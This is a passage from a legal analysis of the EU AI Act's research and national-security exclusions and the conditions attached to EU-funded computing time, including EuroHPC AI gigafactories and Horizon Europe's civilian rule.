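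Bizzaro and Napolitano criticise the exclusions more broadly. They argue that the Act relies on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research, although modern AI research is highly collaborative. They say the GDPR's special rules for research, which were supposed to give scientists flexibility, often created bureaucratic hurdles for smaller institutions. They fear the AI Act will do the same, and ask for detailed guidelines and "safe harbors", meaning conditions under which researchers can be sure they are complying.

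Their description of the Act is not quite accurate, because Article 2(6) does not mention commercial research. The test is whether the purpose is exclusively scientific, so a company can in principle meet it and a university can fail it. But their point about collaboration is sound, because a consortium of universities and companies may have several purposes, and the article does not specify whose purpose counts.

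### Could developers abuse the exclusion?

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the research exemption in the proposed Act could enable regulatory arbitrage, which means using gaps or ambiguities in the law to avoid stricter rules. She sees this risk because the proposal failed to take account of how research increasingly crosses disciplines and involves many public and private organisations. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises her paper.

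Meszaros and colleagues describe how the final Act might let a company develop a model under the guise of science, avoid the early costs of compliance and commercialise the model later. It would be difficult to prove what the company had originally intended.

For general-purpose models, however, the company would gain little from this. The pre-release exclusion already lets it develop a commercial model without calling the work science, and neither exclusion applies once it sells the model.

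A partnership offers more room for abuse. Suppose a university and a software company train a 22-billion-parameter model together on a public machine. The university publishes the weights and claims the research exclusion. The company then builds a product on the unchanged model, so it is the provider of the product but not of the model. If the university's claim succeeds, nobody has the provider's duties for the model, even though the company wanted it for commercial use from the start.

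The word "sole" should prevent this. If the company helped plan or pay for the model in order to use it in products, the partners did not develop it only for research. The consortium agreement and the grant application would be useful evidence. The Commission would find it harder to object if the company had no role in the project and came across the weights later.

Meszaros and colleagues also list four hypothetical ways in which medical developers might get round the Act's limits on testing outside the laboratory:

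- A Belgian company trains a model on data it has collected and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India.
- Developers claim to use a simulation but keep feeding small amounts of live data into it.
- A company splits a diagnostic product into three systems, submits one for approved real-world testing and keeps the other two officially in the laboratory.
- A device in a hospital room silently records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to the laboratory, where the developer tests its predictions.

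These examples mainly concern the pre-release exclusion. Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the provider is based. This argument is strong for the hospital recording but weaker for the tests in India, where neither the patients nor the immediate users of the output are in the EU.

They see a danger in strict enforcement too. Regulators might treat genuine research as commercial, which could discourage it or drive it abroad. Non-profit groups that make free models for disease prediction or disaster response might withdraw, leaving the field to companies from outside the EU. Moving abroad would be little help to developers who want to release a general-purpose model in the EU, since they would have the same duties as a provider based there.

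### Research grants and company research

A research grant or an award of computing time is evidence of what the applicants planned when they applied. It does not prove that a model has only a scientific purpose, because Article 2(6) also depends on how they use the finished model. An application that describes a scientific question and does not mention products would support a claim to the exclusion, but including a business plan would weaken that claim.

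Funding conditions can count against the exclusion. Public funders often require researchers to share results with industry, as Meszaros and colleagues point out, and some require a company as a partner. Sharing a paper or a method with companies should not matter much, because the exclusion concerns the model. An obligation to supply the model itself to businesses is harder to reconcile with a "sole purpose" of research. EUROPA therefore has a weak claim to the exclusion, even though its consortium includes two research institutes.

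Companies can rely on the exclusion if they meet the same test. According to Meszaros and colleagues, an organisation's public or private status may be an indication, but the deciding factor is whether it works exclusively for scientific research. They add that research in public organisations is often more transparent, so its purpose may be easier to demonstrate. *Beware!* reports that some commentators would accept work by corporate research units, such as Google Health, as scientific research in some circumstances.

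The pharmaceutical trade body EFPIA said shortly before the Act entered into force that companies using AI to discover and develop drugs would likely be exempt, according to Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules*. EFPIA's members would save money if this were true, but its position has some support in the text. Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research *regarding AI systems or models*, so the "product" is arguably the AI rather than the drug. A company that builds a model only to find new molecules, and never supplies it to anyone, has a reasonable case for exemption. It would not have one for a commercial model that it bought, since that model's developers did not build it solely for research.

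An AI company that uses an internal model to design its next commercial model has a much weaker case for the exclusion. Pistillo would treat this use as product-oriented because its purpose is to improve the company's AI products.

### Published weights and reuse by companies

The licence is probably the best evidence of a laboratory's purpose in publishing a model. A laboratory that chooses a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 can hardly claim that it supplied the model only for science, so OpenEuroLLM's permissively licensed Prelude checkpoints are unlikely to qualify for the exclusion.

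A research-only licence fits the exclusion better. *Beware!* also recommends that researchers require downloaders to agree that any non-research use changes the model's intended purpose. A downloader who used the model for something else might then take on the provider's obligations. According to *Beware!*, it is uncertain how far such a contract can limit the original provider's liability.

If a company breaks the licence and puts the model in a product, the laboratory should not lose the exclusion for that reason alone. Its position would be weaker if it knowingly tolerated the use or accepted payment. The Act does not clearly say who would then be responsible for the model. The Commission's guidelines do not close this gap, though they could do so by treating the company like one that brings into the EU a model whose developer excluded that market.

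### Very large models shared among partners

Suppose several universities train the 400-billion-parameter model from step one, using 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and share the weights only among themselves. If they built the model to study it and use it for nothing else, Article 2(6) should cover them. *Beware!* accepts that the exclusion extends to direct use by a research collaborator, and Article 2(6) makes no exception for systemic-risk models.

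The universities would then have no duty under the Act to notify the Commission, assess the model's risks or protect its weights. This is hard to defend as policy, because a thief could misuse a stolen research model as easily as a commercial one. Under Recital 25, researchers should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, and Recital 109 encourages voluntary compliance, but neither is a substitute for an enforceable security duty.

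The partners could also easily lose the exclusion. If one university used the model to answer students' questions about enrolment, or a company joined the project and used it to write software for customers, the model would have a purpose other than research. The partners would then have to argue that they had not placed it on the market, which Recital 97 makes harder for systemic-risk models. They could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on permitted uses and notifying the AI Office voluntarily.

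### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission knows that researchers find the exclusions unclear. In a statement on its planned guidelines, it said stakeholders had asked how to apply Article 2(6) and (8) in practice, especially in areas such as pre-clinical research and product development. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the statement, and Interoperable Europe, a portal run by the Commission, mentions the same request in its account of the guidance planned for 2026.

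As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on the research exclusions, so it has given no official answer to the dispute over "sole purpose". It has issued other guidance, including draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which came out on 19 May according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

In October, the European Commission's research department published the fourth edition of the *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026). The guidelines advise scientists who use AI in their work, for instance by reminding them that they remain responsible for the results. This subject is easily confused with the research exclusion, but the guidelines are not binding and do not replace legislation. A laboratory that follows them may be doing good research, but this does not show that its own model falls outside the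 Act.

Future guidelines may concentrate on medicine because stakeholders asked for help there. Projects on public supercomputers mainly need to know whether publishing weights can be part of research, and whose purpose counts in a consortium. Until the Commission answers these questions, a laboratory that wants to rely on the exclusion should write down its research purpose before training starts.

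## Step five: the exclusion for defence and national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that armies and security services use exclusively for defence or national security. It is less clear whether general-purpose models are also exempt, because the clause does not mention models. A defence ministry that trains a model only for itself will probably have no duties under the Act anyway. A company that sells a model to both armies and civilian customers has the usual duties of a provider.

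### The three clauses of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU, has three clauses. Under the competence clause, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. This holds "regardless of the type of entity" that a state entrusts with national security tasks, so the clause can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service.

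The competence clause mentions national security but not defence, and EU law covers some military activities. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that EU working-time rules can apply to armed forces, though not during military operations or certain training.

For AI systems, the exclusive-use clause makes this uncertainty less important. It exempts systems "where and in so far" a supplier markets them, or anyone uses them, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the use. If an army and a hospital both use the same commercial translation tool, only the army's use is exempt.

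In its FAQ, the European Commission says the exemption covers systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. This is a little misleading, because the army's use of the translation tool is exempt even though the developer designed it for civilians.

The output clause covers systems that nobody supplies in the EU. Suppose an American contractor runs an image-analysis system in the United States and sends its reports to the German defence ministry. The Act would normally apply because people in the EU use the output, but the clause exempts the system if that use is exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

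### Dual-use systems and changes of use

Many AI systems are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Recital 24 explains how the Act treats them:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company sells a system only to armed forces | No | Nobody |
| A company sells one system to both an army and the police | Yes | The company |
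| An army adapts a civilian system for military use | Not to the army's use | The supplier, for the civilian product only |
| A civilian authority borrows a military system | Yes, for the civilian use | The authority, unless the system already complies |

The last rule applies even if the new use is temporary. For example, a civil-protection agency might borrow an army's system for analysing drone images after a flood. The agency would then be responsible for compliance, although the army might refuse to give it the technical details it needs. In practice, the rule matters mainly when the new use is high-risk or prohibited.

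Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that developers who supply both public-security and national-security users will have to build at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 does not require this. A company can sell one compliant system to everyone, and security services can still use it for exempt purposes. It would need a second version only if its military customers wanted something the civilian rules do not allow, or if compliance cost more than maintaining two products.

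### Systems but not models

The exclusive-use clause and the output clause cover "AI systems", while the research and pre-release exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". Recital 24, on security, likewise refers only to systems, while Recital 25, on research, refers to both.

The difference has no practical effect for the output clause, because the clause has no models to exempt. The Act applies to model providers only if they place a model on the EU market, and it does not cover a foreign model just because people use its output in the EU.

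A provider's duties could depend on whether the exclusive-use clause covers models as well as systems. On a literal reading, the clause can exempt a military chatbot but never the general-purpose model inside it. The research exclusions are good evidence for this reading, because they are in the same article and do mention models. Article 2(12), which exempts many open-source systems, also supports it. That provision omits models too, and the omission must be deliberate, since Article 53(2) gives open-source models a separate and narrower relief.

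According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the provision in the final stages of the negotiations, by which time the rules for general-purpose models were also under discussion. The opposing argument, that the omission was an accident left over from drafts older than those rules, is therefore possible but not very convincing.

A better argument against the literal reading is that it can produce odd results. Suppose a defence company trains a 22-billion-parameter model, builds it into a tool for planning military operations and sells the tool only to armies. The tool is exempt, but under Recital 97, a provider that supplies a system containing its own model has also placed the model on the market. The company would then have to publish a summary of the model's training content, even though the tool might be secret.

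A court could avoid this result in two ways. It could hold that Recital 97 does not apply when the system is outside the Act, because supplying the system then has no consequences under the Act. Or it could extend the exclusive-use clause to a model that exists only as part of an exempt system. The first seems easier to justify, because it does not require adding a word to the article.

Few commentators have addressed the point directly. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* supports the literal reading, saying that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models still applies to the model's provider when a customer uses a generative AI system exclusively for national security. Modulos sells compliance software, so this is not strong authority. The European Commission's FAQ is also consistent with the literal reading, because it mentions only systems when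 describing the security exemption but both systems and models when describing pre-release research. However, the FAQ is a short summary, and the Commission may simply have followed the Act's wording.

The literal reading is probably correct for models with civilian customers, because the provider would have the same duties if the army had never bought the model. It is harder to defend for a model that only armed forces receive.

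### Which models escape the duties

Even on the literal reading, a security model can fall outside the Act in other ways. The competence clause is not limited to systems, and Article 53 applies only to models on the market. The likely results are:

| Model | Do the model duties apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A defence ministry trains a model and keeps it in-house | Probably not |
| A ministry orders a model from a company and is the only recipient | Probably not |
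| A company develops a model on its own initiative and sells it only to defence ministries | Unclear |
| A company sells the same model to armies and civilian customers | Yes |
| An army fine-tunes a published civilian model for its own use | Yes for the original provider, probably not for the army |

In the in-house case, the ministry does not supply the model to anyone. The exclusion would be harder to claim for a systemic-risk model, because Recital 97 is stricter about in-house use of such models. But the recital cannot override the competence clause, so a ministry that used the model for national security would still have a strong case.

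If the ministry orders the model from a company and never places it on the market, neither is a provider under the Commission's approach. The company can also rely on the competence clause if the work is for national security, since the state has entrusted it with the task. A contract that lets the company reuse the model commercially would change this, because the company would then have its own model to sell.

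The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) criticised an early draft of the Act for leaving it unclear whether the rules covered systems that private firms built without a government order and marketed to states exclusively for military purposes. The final Act resolves this for systems, which are exempt whether a public or private body supplies them, but not for models.

A company that sells a finished model to a ministry is supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so it has probably placed the model on the market. The company can hardly claim that the state entrusted it with developing the model, because no state asked for the model. Its best argument would be that the ministry's use falls under national security and that the Act must not interfere with that use, but this protects the ministry better than the company. A careful supplier would either prepare the documents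 or obtain a government contract before training starts.

Fine-tuning for military use rarely creates a new provider, because few modifications pass the one-third test from step one. An army whose modification did pass would be in the same position as the ministry with an in-house model. The original provider's duties would not change, because it also released the model to civilians.

A military model can also become civilian. If a defence ministry let companies use its model in products, it would probably be placing the model on the market and would become its provider. It would then have to summarise training data that might be classified. It is less clear whether transferring the model to another ministry, for instance to help with tax collection, would count as placing it on the market, because the transfer may not be a commercial activity. Recital 24 makes the new user of a system responsible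 for compliance, but the Act has no matching rule for models.

EU bodies have less scope to use the exclusion than member states. The Act applies to EU institutions and agencies when they provide or use AI systems, and the competence clause protects only member states' powers over national security. An EU agency could rely on the exclusive-use clause for a defence system. If it released a general-purpose model for defence purposes, it would have to argue that the work was outside EU law, which is difficult because the agency itself exists under EU law.

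EuroHPC has its own conditions for defence work on its machines, but they cannot widen or narrow Article 2(3).

### What the Court of Justice has decided

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions and says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have argued that this takes their security measures out of EU law, but the Court of Justice has not accepted that argument when the measures impose duties on private companies.

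The Court gave its main rulings on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law that let the government order telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and joined cases) concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to store such data. Several governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications could not apply to these laws because they protected national security.

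According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, the directive covers national laws that require companies to retain the data or forward it to security agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that Article 4(2) did not change that conclusion. A state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by adopting a measure for national security.

The Court distinguished these laws from measures a state carries out itself. The directive does not apply if an intelligence service intercepts messages directly, without imposing any duty on a telecoms company. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

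Some security measures were still legal under EU law. The Court allowed states to order general data retention for a limited time if they faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable. Governments therefore had to justify their measures, which they had hoped to avoid.

### Do the rulings apply to model providers?

The Commission could rely on the rulings if a government tried to exempt an ordinary commercial model from the Act. Suppose a company sells a systemic-risk model to banks, hospitals and its country's intelligence service. The government declares the model essential to national security and tells the company not to report incidents to the AI Office. That declaration alone should not remove the reporting duty, which applies to a private company because of what it sells on the EU market, much as the privacy directive applied to telecoms companies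 because of the service they provided.

The government might have a narrower defence. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state does not have to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. That could justify withholding details of how the intelligence service uses the model. Withholding the company's general test results would be much harder to justify this way, and the Court interprets security exceptions strictly.

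The rulings are less useful against the exclusive-use clause, because the EU legislature wrote that exemption. A Verfassungsblog article says the clause arguably conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, because the clause exempts private companies as well as governments. The article treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which takes precedence over a regulation such as the AI Act.

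This goes further than the rulings seem to. The Court was interpreting the scope of a particular directive. In 2006 it had held that airlines' transfers of passenger data to the United States for security purposes fell outside the data protection law of the time. In *La Quadrature du Net* it explained that the earlier case had ended differently because the older law excluded security-related processing in general, whether by states or companies. The AI Act's exclusive-use clause also applies regardless of the type of entity, so it looks more like that older law.

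The EU deciding not to impose a duty is also different from a member state escaping one that the EU has imposed. The treaties do not obviously require the EU to regulate a company that makes targeting software for armies. A court would probably still interpret "exclusively" strictly.

The rulings matter more for models because the exclusive-use clause does not mention them, so a provider has to rely mainly on the competence clause. That clause closely follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which the Court has already interpreted. Because the clause expressly covers entrusted bodies, a contractor carrying out a security task for a state has a good case under it, but a company that merely has an intelligence service as a customer has a poor one.

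Other EU laws can apply even when the AI Act does not. Verfassungsblog points out that data protection rules still apply if private companies or the police originally collected the personal data. For instance, if a contractor trained an intelligence model on a telecoms company's records, both would have to comply with those rules.

### National security, defence and law enforcement

The exclusion does not cover law enforcement, which the Act defines as work to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, including protecting against threats to "public security". The Act does not define national security, defence or military purposes.

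The Court of Justice defined national security in *La Quadrature du Net* as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Public security has a similar definition in EU law, and terrorism can threaten both. According to the Court, a threat to national security differs in nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general risk of disturbances or serious crime.

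Verfassungsblog distinguishes national security from public security partly by timing: a national-security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. A judge may be able to apply this test to a surveillance order, but a developer cannot easily apply it to an AI system, because they have to decide whether to comply before anyone knows which threats the system will be used against.

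The exclusion also does not depend on which institution uses the system. An interior ministry might use the same data-analysis tool to look for a foreign spy network, which falls under national security, and to investigate burglaries, which falls under law enforcement. If the supplier sold the tool for both purposes, the Act covers it, although the ministry's counter-espionage use remains exempt. Checking visa applications does not become a matter of national security just because a few applicants might be dangerous, though governments may be tempted to claim the exclusion for border control too.

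For a general-purpose model, these distinctions matter mainly when a supplier claims that its *only* customers are security services. One sale to an ordinary police force for criminal investigations would undermine that claim. Otherwise, the provider's duties do not depend on which public authority uses the model, so a model sold to police forces is covered like any other.

### Is the exclusion justified?

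Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on three grounds. The first is competence, since national security is the responsibility of member states. The Court's rulings weaken this argument for private suppliers but not for a state's own intelligence work, and they do not require the EU to regulate everything it has the power to regulate.

Secrecy is the more practical concern. The recital refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national-security work. A public summary of training content could reveal what an intelligence service collects, and an incident report could expose a weakness in a military tool. Supporters of the exclusion can reasonably argue that a civilian regulator is poorly placed to handle such information.

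Critics can reply that secrecy calls for different procedures rather than a complete exemption. For example, the Act already has police forces register many of their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. A similar arrangement could let a security-cleared inspector examine an intelligence service's systems. This would be harder to organise for models, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and states might refuse to give it classified material.

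The recital's remaining argument is that public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. This is persuasive for weapons, since the laws of war already govern whom soldiers may attack. It is less persuasive for an army's recruitment software, which is still exempt if the army uses it exclusively for defence purposes. The argument does not apply to domestic intelligence, for which the recital relies instead on national rules that vary considerably between countries.

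Civil-society groups opposed a broad exclusion early on. In a 2022 legal opinion for ECNL, Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, argued that the Act could not contain a blanket exemption for national security, because any exemption must be proportionate and must not undermine EU law, such as the rules on the internal market or data protection. He also called for a ban on AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain or challenge. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19 were among the groups that endorsed ECNL's proposals on military and security AI, according to EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022).

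The legislators did not adopt this approach. Korff's argument about proportionality is still persuasive when a government stretches the term "national security" to cover ordinary policing. It is weaker against the exclusion itself, because it tends to assume that the EU must regulate the field and then justify each exception. A defender of the exclusion could say that the EU has left the field to its member states, whose courts and parliaments can regulate it.

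Critics mainly fear that governments will abuse the exemption. Computer Weekly reported that ECNL's later evaluation of the final Act listed the blanket exemption, including for remote biometric identification (such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd), among the Act's fundamental flaws. The Act strictly limits police use of this technology in real time, but a government could try to avoid those limits by describing the same surveillance as national security. Verfassungsblog cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments used spyware against journalists, politicians and others, as a bad precedent for broad claims of national security.

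The word "exclusively" provides some protection, because a system that is also used for ordinary policing stays under the Act. But someone has to discover that second use first, and security services do not usually publish what they do. National courts and the European Convention on Human Rights also offer a check, but mostly after harm has occurred. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a separate treaty, has a similar exclusion for national security but includes a reminder of states' human-rights obligations.

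Verfassungsblog argues that few suppliers are likely to find it profitable to build systems solely for national security to avoid the Act. This seems right for general-purpose models, which are expensive to train. Complying with the basic duties costs comparatively little, so a provider that gave up all civilian customers to avoid them would lose far more than it saved. The exclusion is therefore more likely to matter for models that governments order or train themselves, where commercial sales were never the aim.

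## Conditions attached to public computing time, including defence work

A model outside the AI Act may still have to meet conditions attached to public money or public computing time. Most EU research grants can pay only for civilian work, but since December 2025 some EU programmes have been able to support dual-use and defence projects too. EuroHPC's regulation no longer directs users of its supercomputers to focus on civilian applications. In its published calls, EuroHPC asks users for little that would make a powerful model safer, although it has the power to ask for more.

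### Horizon Europe's civilian rule

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research programme. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025) summarises Article 7(1) of the programme's founding law as requiring an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The EU supports defence research separately, through the European Defence Fund.

The rule concerns the focus of the funded work, so a project should not become ineligible just because an army might later use its results. For example, a university could use a Horizon Europe grant to train and publish a translation model that a defence ministry later downloads, but not to tune the model for translating intercepted military radio traffic.

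If the ministry builds the university's model into a tool for its soldiers, the AI Act's security exclusion exempts the tool, but a project to build that tool would not have qualified for the grant under the civilian rule.

The civilian rule also depends on the source of funding, not on which computer is used. In the 2021 version of the EuroHPC regulation on EUR-Lex, Horizon Europe paid for research projects, while the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the deployment of digital technology, paid for supercomputers. In January 2026 the Council deleted the paragraphs that made this division, so it is now harder to tell from the regulation which programme pays for a given hour of computing. If Horizon Europe money bought time at a gigafactory, the civilian rule would arguably apply to that time.

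### What changed in December 2025

Regulation 2025/2653 entered into force on 23 December 2025 and amended five EU funding laws to encourage investment in defence. It kept the civilian rule but made an exception for the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups and smaller companies whose innovations are too risky for private investors.

Most of the Accelerator's support may now go to projects with potential dual-use applications, provided that they also advance civilian use. Its scale-up scheme, which invests directly in companies, may also support critical defence technologies. To receive this funding, a company must be established in the EU, Ukraine or an associated country of the European Economic Area. If a company from elsewhere controls the applicant, the applicant normally needs security guarantees approved by its host government.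 These allowances do not extend to a university consortium with an ordinary Horizon Europe grant, which must still do civilian work.

The changes to the Digital Europe Programme are broader. Supporting dual-use projects is now one of its general objectives, and defence is one of the public-interest areas in which it can help organisations adopt AI and supercomputing. For technologies with dual-use potential, the programme may exclude foreign-controlled companies where security strictly requires it, and may also bar them from computing capacity it has funded.

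The programme also gained an objective to deploy and operate AI factories and gigafactories. Here the binding articles and the recitals differ:

| Subject | Binding articles | Recitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EIC Accelerator | May support dual-use projects and, through the scale-up scheme, critical defence technologies | Call this a targeted exception for the current EU budget period (recital 6) |
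| Digital Europe Programme | Supports dual-use projects as a general objective | Want this support under all the programme's specific objectives (recital 13) |
| AI factories and gigafactories | Allow EU funding to deploy and operate them, without mentioning defence | Link them to defence AI and the defence industry (recitals 4 and 14) |

Recital 4 is the most explicit about defence, saying that gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. Recital 14 adds that next-generation models need large computing infrastructure for breakthroughs in fields including defence.

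These recitals would make it hard to argue that the legislators wanted gigafactories to be purely civilian, especially as dual-use support is now a binding objective of a programme that can fund them. But the recitals do not require any gigafactory to accept a military project or reserve computing time for one.

The same regulation added defence to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), which steers money from existing EU programmes towards chosen technologies. STEP had directed almost €24 billion to projects since March 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU expands strategic technology funding to include defence sector* (2026). EuroHPC JU says its gigafactory call contributes to STEP's objectives. This is weak evidence of a military purpose, because gigafactories would fit equally well under STEP's digital sector.

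A news headline dated 17 June 2026, listed beside EUbusiness' *EU Council paves way for the creation of AI gigafactories* (2026), mentioned a €100 million call for growing defence companies and an extension of research funding to defence. It probably refers to the EIC scale-up scheme, which the December regulation had already opened to defence. The headline does not show that the EU has lifted the civilian rule for the rest of Horizon Europe, which would require a further change to the programme's law.

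### Defence work on existing supercomputers

The 2021 EuroHPC regulation said that use of EuroHPC supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". But Article 17(9) required EuroHPC's executive director to grant direct access, at the EU's request, in cases the EU considered essential for its security and defence.

The version of Article 16(1) that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026 omits the civilian requirement but keeps the route in Article 17(9). Most machines are now primarily for publicly funded research and innovation, public-sector applications, and innovation by smaller companies. A defence ministry's model for planning spare-parts supply could arguably count as a public-sector application. A 2021 recital still refers to civilian applications, but it cannot restore a requirement that the article no longer contains.

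The need for secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. Under Article 17(7), as reproduced on EUR-Lex, users of the EU's share must take an open-science approach to sharing what they learn, except for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) working on their own innovations. A ministry could hardly do this with a secret model, but a small defence company could rely on the exception. The EU could also set different terms for direct access.

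A ministry would probably find it easier to use its own country's share of a EuroHPC supercomputer than the EU's share. EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the EU and participating states, defines access rights only for the EU's share. That share cannot exceed 50% of a high-end machine, and the participating states divide the rest.

### Strategic and security projects at gigafactories

Article 12b of the amended EuroHPC regulation sets separate access rules for gigafactories. Under paragraph 14, the Governing Board must set general conditions for the EU's access time and adopt specific rules for projects the EU considers strategic and for projects related to security.

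Paragraph 14 does not define "security" or mention defence. Article 17(9) refers to "security and defence", so a strict reader could argue that the special rules for gigafactories do not cover purely military projects, which would then have to meet the general conditions. The Board will more likely treat defence as a kind of security, because otherwise the special rules for sensitive work would exclude the most sensitive projects.

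No single country can block these rules. Adopting them requires votes in favour from the EU and at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of all participating states' population.

As of 5 December 2026, EuroHPC does not appear to have adopted the security rules. No title refers to them among the decisions that EuroHPC JU lists for 11 March to 4 May, or among those listed in its *Documents* for 23 July to 23 November. The delay is understandable because no gigafactory is running yet, but it means that consortia are designing their sites, and ministries are deciding whether to pay for time on them, without knowing the terms on which security projects will get access.

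EuroHPC already uses the strategic route on existing supercomputers. In October 2026 it published a decision endorsing computing time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather. The 2021 regulation had named the project as an example of a strategic initiative.

### Who gets free time

Paragraph 15 opens the EU's share of a gigafactory to users in member states and in countries associated with certain EU programmes. Some of them do not have to pay:

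| User | Is the EU's gigafactory time free? |
| --- | --- |
| Public university or civilian ministry | Yes |
| Defence ministry | Probably, subject to the security rules |
| Start-up or other SME developing its own technology | Yes, for private innovation |
| Large company in an EU-funded research project | Yes, for applications related to that project |
| Large company training its own commercial model | Not normally |

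The defence ministry qualifies for free computing time because paragraph 15 gives it to bodies governed by public law, without excluding the armed forces. A large arms manufacturer would have to pay unless its work was related to a qualifying EU project. If that project had a Horizon Europe grant, it would normally have to be civilian.

The EU must also reserve some capacity for research projects it funds and give them priority in scheduling. The Governing Board must monitor how much time each type of user receives and correct significant imbalances. If security projects took so many hours that universities could not get time, the Board would have grounds to intervene.

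### Hosting agreements and the public governance body

Paragraph 17 lists what each hosting agreement between EuroHPC and a gigafactory must contain. Besides ownership and funding, it has to cover:

- proportionate EU scrutiny and control of the site, to protect the EU's strategic interests, autonomy and security;
- access conditions for EU users, and eligibility rules for users from elsewhere;
- a yearly audit report on how the EU's share of computing time was used.

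The Court of Justice of the EU has jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement. The list includes no duty to test models or report incidents, but the access conditions for EU users could include one.

Under paragraph 18, each gigafactory must also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that help to pay for the site. The operator needs its approval before it can:

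- sign an access agreement with an organisation from a non-EU country, if that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security;
- make major changes to the site's finances, ownership or control, such as moving critical assets out of the EU;
- significantly change the site's strategic purpose.

The body has no general power to approve training runs or model releases. An operator would not need its approval to let a French company train a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold for systemic risk, but might need it for a much smaller contract with a company from outside the EU. The operator would probably also need approval to turn a civilian site into a mainly military one, because this would change the site's purpose, but not to sign a single contract with an army.

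These controls deal mainly with foreign influence. A note by the Council of the EU likewise describes stricter rules on foreign members of gigafactory consortia as a way to fend off threats to the EU's security and defence. The controls could still reduce some risks from AI, for example by keeping a hostile government's company away from the processors. They do much less about dangerous models trained by trusted European customers.

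### What users have to promise

Scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects can apply for six months of computing time through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). The next deadline is 11 December 2026.

The call notice has no civilian-use clause, but the call is for scientific research that relies on AI models, so an army's operational tool would not fit it. The notice sets no security requirements for model weights and does not mention the AI Act. It includes a focus on "ethical" AI but does not define the word. Reviewers assess each project's excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its implementation. The notice provides for a technical review and a peer review, but not for a separate ethics review.

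According to EuroHPC JU's FAQ on AI factories, users generally commit to acknowledging the computing time in their publications, contributing to events that publicise results, and submitting a final report. Individual calls can add further conditions. In the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for computing time, EuroHPC and the Commission required applicants to commit to complying with the AI Act.

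The gigafactory specifications by EuroHPC JU are more detailed, but they mostly bind the operator. The project "shall be implemented in compliance with" the GDPR and the AI Act, and the operator must handle data in its core systems in line with "any requirements imposed under" those laws. Neither clause extends the AI Act to models the Act excludes. If the Act requires nothing of a university's research model, the operator can comply fully even if the university does no testing. But the sites will have to offer tools for auditing AI and checking compliance among their ready-made services, which could make voluntary testing cheaper.

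Under the specifications, gigafactories are not limited to civilian use and are expected to support applications "with potential dual-use implications". For sensitive work, such as defence-related research, the operator must add physical security and follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

But a gigafactory does not have to be equipped to handle classified information. A ministry could train a model there on public satellite images and unclassified maintenance records. To add secret intelligence reports, it would have to find a site that could handle them or do that part of the training on its own machines.

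### What a funder could require of an excluded model

Suppose the universities from step four apply for public time to train their 400-billion-parameter model, using 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. They will share it only among themselves, for research, so the Act probably requires nothing of them. EuroHPC could still make the computing time conditional on:

- **Evaluations:** testing the model for dangerous capabilities at agreed points in training and reporting the results;
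- **Incident reports:** telling EuroHPC promptly if someone steals the weights or misuses the model;
- **Security:** restricting who can copy the weights, logging access, and agreeing with the computing centre who protects what;
- **Changes of purpose:** giving notice before sharing the model more widely or using it for anything except research.

EuroHPC could attach conditions to computing time without a change to the AI Act. Article 16(2) of its 2021 regulation already allows the Governing Board to set specific access conditions for different types of users or applications, and Article 12b(14) gives the Board similar discretion at gigafactories.

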